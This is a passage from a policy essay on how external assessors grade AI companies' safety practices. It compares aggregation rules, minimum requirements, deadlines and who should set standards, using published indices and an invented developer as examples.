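| Published criteria | Describe in advance what assessors look at and what each grade means | Hospital inspectors disagreed partly because they were unsure what the categories meant |
| Several assessors | Have them judge independently, then discuss their differences | Simulated groups of hospital inspectors were more consistent than individuals; food inspectors found more violations after working in pairs |
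| Written reasons | Explain how strengths and weaknesses led to the verdict | One word concealed Caversham's four good ratings; outsiders can't reconcile OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
| Dated corrections | Set a deadline for each serious weakness and return to check | IAEA teams find progress when they return; the South African hospitals doubled their compliance |
| A stated consequence | Name who will act, and how, if the company doesn't improve | OpenAI's judgment stopped a release because the company could act on it |
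| A purpose other than licensing | Keep the review separate from decisions about whether the company may operate | Danish controllers reported far more once they were safe from punishment; managers rate more generously when pay is at stake |

The evidence is strongest for using several assessors, because it includes a randomised experiment with real inspectors. Giving written reasons has the weakest support, which comes from individual cases, though it is hard to think of a good argument for withholding the reasons.

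Publishing the criteria makes it easier for companies to prepare for the assessment instead of improving. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. An assessor can publish the description of each grade but withhold the interview questions and the choice of which past releases to examine. Larkfield would then know that assessors would ask who can stop a release, but not which employees they would ask.

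The last two conditions also conflict, because a consequence can bring back the fear that a review outside licensing was supposed to avoid. The best way to reconcile them is to apply the consequence when a company fails to correct a weakness, not when it is found. If Larkfield's engineers admit that nobody can delay a launch, the company should get a deadline to fix this, and its staff should not suffer for their honesty. If nothing has changed by the deadline, the assessor should publish that and inform the regulator. The regulator can then use its own evidence to decide whether Larkfield may keep releasing models. It will need a threshold for that decision, at least one stated in words.

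## How can a grade without a threshold hide a missing standard?

An assessor can publish its criteria, use several graders and explain every grade without deciding how well a company must perform. Readers may not notice, because a letter grade looks like a verdict and they can supply their own standard, such as a C being a pass at school. Six common features of grading schemes make the omission hard to see, and all six can also affect schemes that report numbers but have no pass mark.

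### Better than the competition

When graders have no standard, the easiest substitute is to compare developers with each other. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a "comparatively detailed" safety framework, OpenAI with "comparatively broad" risk assessment, and Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers. Even if these comparisons are accurate, a reader can't tell from them whether the framework is detailed enough or the risk assessment broad enough.

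In Existential Safety, the institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored above the other six only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. The institute doesn't claim that the leaders are good, but someone who sees only the ranking will learn that these three lead the field in preparing for very advanced AI without learning that none of them has a plan.

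Companies also use comparisons in their own policies. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so it doesn't apply if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. The version of Anthropic's policy that they assessed let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. But ten companies could each add little to the risk that the other nine already pose and together be responsible for all of it.

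The best argument for comparing companies is that it puts pressure on those that lag behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore the threshold. These are good reasons to rank companies and to apply any threshold to all of them, but the top-ranked company may still be unsafe.

### Strengths that offset weaknesses

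Anthropic's overall C+ in the Index includes a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for Existential Safety. The company could have received the same overall grade with a zero for Existential Safety, meaning no preparation at all for keeping control of very advanced AI. If the institute rounds down, as it seems to, a D+ stands for an average between 1.3 and 1.7 points. Replacing it with a zero would lower Anthropic's overall score from 2.66 to between 2.38 and 2.44, which is still a C+.

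In October 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for AI companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, checked six companies' policies against them, giving two points for each practice a company met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet. Anthropic got 82%, a B on their scale. Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 75% and OpenAI 74%, all Cs. The reviewers considered it a particular priority for companies to publish a policy on what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Microsoft had referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. Only Anthropic had published one, so the other three companies got their Cs without meeting this priority.

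SaferAI's percentages have the same problem. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored 5% on measures to reduce risk and NVIDIA scored 14%.

In all these cases, the assessors published the separate scores along with the total, so a careful reader can find the weakness. Offsetting is sometimes right. On some of SaferAI's criteria, a company that doesn't test thoroughly can still get full marks by having outsiders do it, because either approach produces the evidence. But a company can't make up for losing control of a model by publishing its system prompts (the model's standing instructions). A plain average treats all strengths as interchangeable, so an assessor has to decide which ones can replace which others.

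### Judging a company by its own policy

A weak policy is easy to follow. If Larkfield, the invented developer, lets its executives decide which risks are acceptable, an auditor who checks compliance can confirm only that the executives accepted the risk every time. Larkfield can then advertise the auditor's finding, and the public may take it as evidence that the risk is acceptable.

The assessment is circular because the outside assessor starts from the company's own view of acceptable risk and ends up reporting it as an independent finding. California's SB 53 has this weakness. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

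xAI's framework illustrates how much a change in wording can matter. In the draft of February 2025, the company committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations. In the final version of that August, it wrote "we may notify". A company that told nobody would have broken the first promise but not the second, so its record of compliance could improve without any change in its behaviour.

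Outside reviewers may still check a company only against its own rules. Anthropic's commitment to roughly annual third-party reviews covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". SaferAI gave the company 75% for this, one of the highest scores on that criterion. Two of the seven criteria in the GovAI rubric from Alaga and colleagues also reward easy promises: how difficult the commitments are to meet, and how likely the company is to comply. A framework that promised almost nothing could get an A on both. The rubric's credibility criterion, which assesses whether the promises would keep risk acceptable, stops such a framework from looking good.

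There is a case for letting companies write their own policies. They know their systems best and can revise a policy faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the public can hold a company only to promises it has made. But even if a company writes its own procedures, someone else can decide what they have to achieve. Alaga and colleagues think that governments should ultimately decide whether frameworks are adequate, so that companies don't "grade their own homework", and that academia and civil society should contribute to those decisions.

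### Improvements with no date

The Future of Life Institute recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework, but none of its main recommendations to the nine companies has a deadline. It also notes that the shortage of quantitative thresholds in safety frameworks has persisted since earlier editions. Without deadlines, a company could receive the same advice twice a year indefinitely.

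Companies make undated promises too. In SaferAI's assessment, the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, partly because companies described research they hoped to do. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" but did not say what they were or when they might be ready. This describes an unsolved problem honestly, but the company could keep such a promise for decades without solving the problem.

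Formal tracking isn't enough to prevent this, since some American nuclear plants left safety culture issues open for years under the NRC's supervision.

A nonprofit has no power to impose deadlines, but it can publish the date by which it expects a change and report in the next edition whether the company made the change by then. Where nobody knows how to solve the problem, the assessor can set a date for a decision instead of a solution. For example, if a developer has no credible way to control a more capable model by next June, it shouldn't start training one.

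### Expectations that drift

Graders learn what is normal from the companies they grade. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, included a team dedicated to finding new categories of risk. When Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks in 2025, nine scored 0% on looking for previously unknown risks and none scored above 10%. Someone who started grading that year might have thought it odd to expect such a team, since no company was then promising one.

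SaferAI's researchers noticed the gap because the criterion was on their written list. But their 54% benchmark combines the companies' best current commitments, so it falls when a leading company drops one. It leaves out OpenAI's old promise and would have been higher if OpenAI had kept it.

It is harder to show that graders themselves have become more lenient. Anthropic received a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index, although between the two it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It may have improved enough elsewhere to make up for this, or the reviewers may have come to expect less of every company. The institute kept 35 of its indicators and most of its panel, which makes the editions easier to compare, but reviewers can still accept less on the same indicator the second time.

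Expectations can also rise. Anthropic scored 82% in the 2023 review and 34% from SaferAI two years later, but the two assessments used different criteria, so the percentages alone don't show whether its safety practices got worse or the test got harder.

Standards probably should rise as models become more dangerous, but assessors should announce the change. They can detect unannounced drift by grading the same invented company, such as Larkfield, in every edition. If Larkfield got a D last year and gets a C this year for an identical file, the panel's standards have changed.

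### Credit for having a commitment

Ten of the twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored at least 50% for having a protocol for deciding whether a model may go ahead, their best result on decision-making. Yet all twelve scored poorly on defining how much risk they accept. A company can therefore earn credit for specifying who will meet and which reports they will read, without specifying what would make them say no. A good score for procedure then helps to hide that the company itself lacks a standard.

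The 2023 review had a milder version of the problem. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the wording was too broad or vague, since a company could meet it with a single unimportant paper.

Graders who use holistic judgment have an advantage here over those who use a checklist. The Index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but also considered that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts what someone may say against the company. They could lower the grade for that conduct, while a scorer who looks only at the policy has to give credit for what it says.

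Checking whether a procedure exists is still useful, because outsiders can do it and because a company with no procedure for stopping a release can't have a good one. Low scores on such checks are therefore better evidence of poor safety practices than high scores are of good ones.

### Would a pass mark solve these problems?

A pass mark would force the assessor to say which score is good enough, but on its own it would do little about how companies get that score.

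| Feature | Does it affect numbers that have no pass mark? | Would a pass mark on the total help? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with competitors | Yes | Only if the assessor doesn't derive it from competitors' scores |
| Offsetting | Yes, if the assessor averages | No; each essential area needs its own minimum |
| The company's own policy as the standard | Yes, if the number measures compliance | No; a weak policy makes a high score easy |
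| No date for improvements | Yes | Only if something happens by a set date when a company fails |
| Drifting expectations | Yes, though detailed written criteria slow the drift | No; the same number can come to require less |
| Credit for presence | Yes, often more than letter grades | No; a company can pass on paper |

### Two developers under different rules

How much offsetting matters depends on how the assessor combines the scores. Suppose an assessor scores two developers from 0 to 4 in six areas. Developer A gets 3.5, 3, 3, 0.5, 3 and 3.5, with the 0.5 for independent power to halt a release, as at Larkfield. Developer B gets 2.5 in every area.

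| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.75 | 2.50 | A |
| Median | 3.00 | 2.50 | A |
| Product of three category averages | 18.5 | 15.6 | A |
| Geometric mean | 2.34 | 2.50 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 2.50 | B |
| At least 1 required in every area | Fails | Passes | B |

A would still win on average score if it got zero for the power to halt a release, because 16 points divided by six is 2.67.

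To get the geometric mean, the assessor multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. A's scores multiply to about 165, which gives a mean of 2.34. But high scores can still make up for low ones. If A raised its 0.5 to just 0.74, its mean would match B's.

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. If the assessor numbered the same levels from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, A would score 3.53 and B would score 3.50. A would now be ahead, although neither the companies nor the assessor's opinion of them had changed.

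The third row of the table follows GovAI's suggestion of multiplying category scores. It groups the six areas into three pairs in the order given and averages each pair before multiplying. A's 0.5 becomes part of an average of 1.75, so A wins, and it would win however the assessor paired the areas. Multiplying works when a framework fails everything in a category, because the category then scores zero. It protects much less against a single failure in an otherwise good category.

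Only the minimum requirement excludes A regardless of its other scores. The lowest-score rule ranks A last but doesn't determine whether 0.5 is acceptable.

In this example, a minimum is also less sensitive to errors than a pass mark of 2.5 on the average would be. B's average is exactly 2.5, so it would pass, but if a reviewer scored it 0.3 too low in just one area, its average would fall to 2.45 and it would fail. When errors are equally likely in either direction, a company exactly at the pass mark will fail about half the time, however small the errors are. A reviewer who is 0.3 too harsh in every area would fail both companies, since A's average would fall to 2.45 and B's to 2.2.

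The same errors don't affect the verdicts under a minimum of 1, because neither developer is close to it. At best A's 0.5 becomes 0.8, which still fails, and at worst B's scores become 2.2, which still pass. A developer close to the minimum could easily fail by mistake, and the danger grows with the number of minimums. Suppose a developer deserves 1.3 in all six areas, and errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. It has a 16% chance of scoring below 1 in any given area, but a 65% chance in at least one of the six. With only two minimums, the chance of a mistaken failure would be 29%. An assessor should therefore set few minimums and have a second team check any result near one.

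### A mixed scheme

The most promising answer to these criticisms is to combine thresholds with grades. Minimum requirements rule out the worst failures, and assessors use graded judgment for everything above those minimums.

The minimums should cover practices that nothing else can replace and that an assessor can check without much interpretation. Three candidates follow from gaps that assessors have already found:

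- Someone independent of the executives can halt a release. This is feasible, because OpenAI's framework already lets the board reverse its leadership's decisions.
- Outsiders test the most capable models before wide use inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".
- Outside testers can publish their findings without the company suppressing them. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI assessed commits to this.

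Since no company meets the last one, a minimum doesn't have to be something the industry already does.

A company could meet all three only on paper, so the assessor has to check that they work. A board committee with the power to stop a release can't use it if it hears about the release afterwards. The assessor should ask when the committee last considered a delay, what it knew at the time and what happened next.

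Above the minimums, assessors would grade each area separately and explain their grades. They would also define the lowest acceptable grade by the decision it supports. For instance, a C could mean "we would support this company continuing to release models like its current ones for another year". A grader who gives a C has to be willing to defend that decision, so it isn't enough for the company to be better than its competitors or to have a well-written policy.

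Each serious weakness would have a description of the evidence that would show the company had fixed it, a deadline, and a stated consequence for missing it. Many calls for restraint in AI are vaguer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if other companies did the same, but the Future of Life Institute points out that their proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

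Under this scheme, developer A may not release new models until someone independent can stop a release. It gets no grace period, because the requirement exists to prevent releases without that safeguard. Developer B is judged "acceptable with improvements required" and has, say, six months to correct its most serious weaknesses. If it doesn't, it loses that verdict and the regulator restricts its releases.

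B's verdict should also expire if the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture, with additional reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

The scheme would be more expensive than grading public documents, and it would work only if the assessor had access to the company and someone could enforce the result. A nonprofit could run a weaker version by publishing its minimums, dating its recommendations and naming the companies it considers unacceptable. It would have to rely on customers, investors and governments to act on what it published.

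### Who sets the minimum, and can it be too low?

If developers set the minimum, the assessment becomes circular again. If each auditor sets its own, developers can choose the most lenient auditor. A regulator has a better claim to decide, because the public bears much of the risk and can hold a government accountable. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees US financial auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body could also write the minimums, with help from people who know how AI companies work.

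Governments can ask for more than the industry already does. The UK's list of 42 practices in 2023 included some that none of the six companies met, such as preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it. But that list was only guidance, so companies had little reason to fight it. A minimum standard that could stop a release would attract far more lobbying. California considered having a state commission write a minimum standard for AI systems but dropped the idea before passing SB 813.

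A minimum can be too low, and even a suitable one can become too low later, much as the NRC's fixed thresholds for signs of a weak safety culture became harder to reach.

Whoever sets the minimum can test a draft before using it. One test is to describe several invented developers that almost everyone would call unacceptable and apply the draft to them. If Larkfield passes, the draft is too weak. Another is to apply the draft to real companies as they were shortly before a serious incident. If all of them would have passed, the draft may be checking for the wrong things. The setter should then publish which current companies would fail. If none would, the setter needs to explain why it thinks they are all good enough, since the other possibility is that it based the minimum on what they already do.

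These tests can catch a minimum that is obviously too low, but they can't prove that a minimum is high enough, because nobody yet knows how much each practice reduces the risk. Meeting the minimums means only that an assessor didn't find one of the few failures the regulator has agreed not to tolerate, so it should never count as proof of safety.

### Five questions to ask about a published grade

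A reader can learn a lot about a grade by asking five questions, without studying its whole method. The answers below are for Anthropic's C+ in the AI Safety Index.

1. **What is the lowest acceptable grade, and what is it acceptable for?** The Future of Life Institute considers a C+ far from adequate but doesn't say which grade would be adequate, or for what.
2. **Could every company fail?** Yes, because the reviewers compare companies with written descriptions, not with each other.
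3. **Is there a weakness that no strength elsewhere can make up for?** No. Anthropic would have received the same overall letter with a zero for Existential Safety.
4. **Who wrote the standard, and can the company change it?** The institute wrote the grading scales, and Anthropic can't change them. But Anthropic can weaken its own policy, and then it is up to the reviewers to notice and lower the grade.
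5. **What happens if the company changes nothing, and when?** The institute attaches no date or penalty to its recommendations, so Anthropic could change nothing and simply wait for its next grade.
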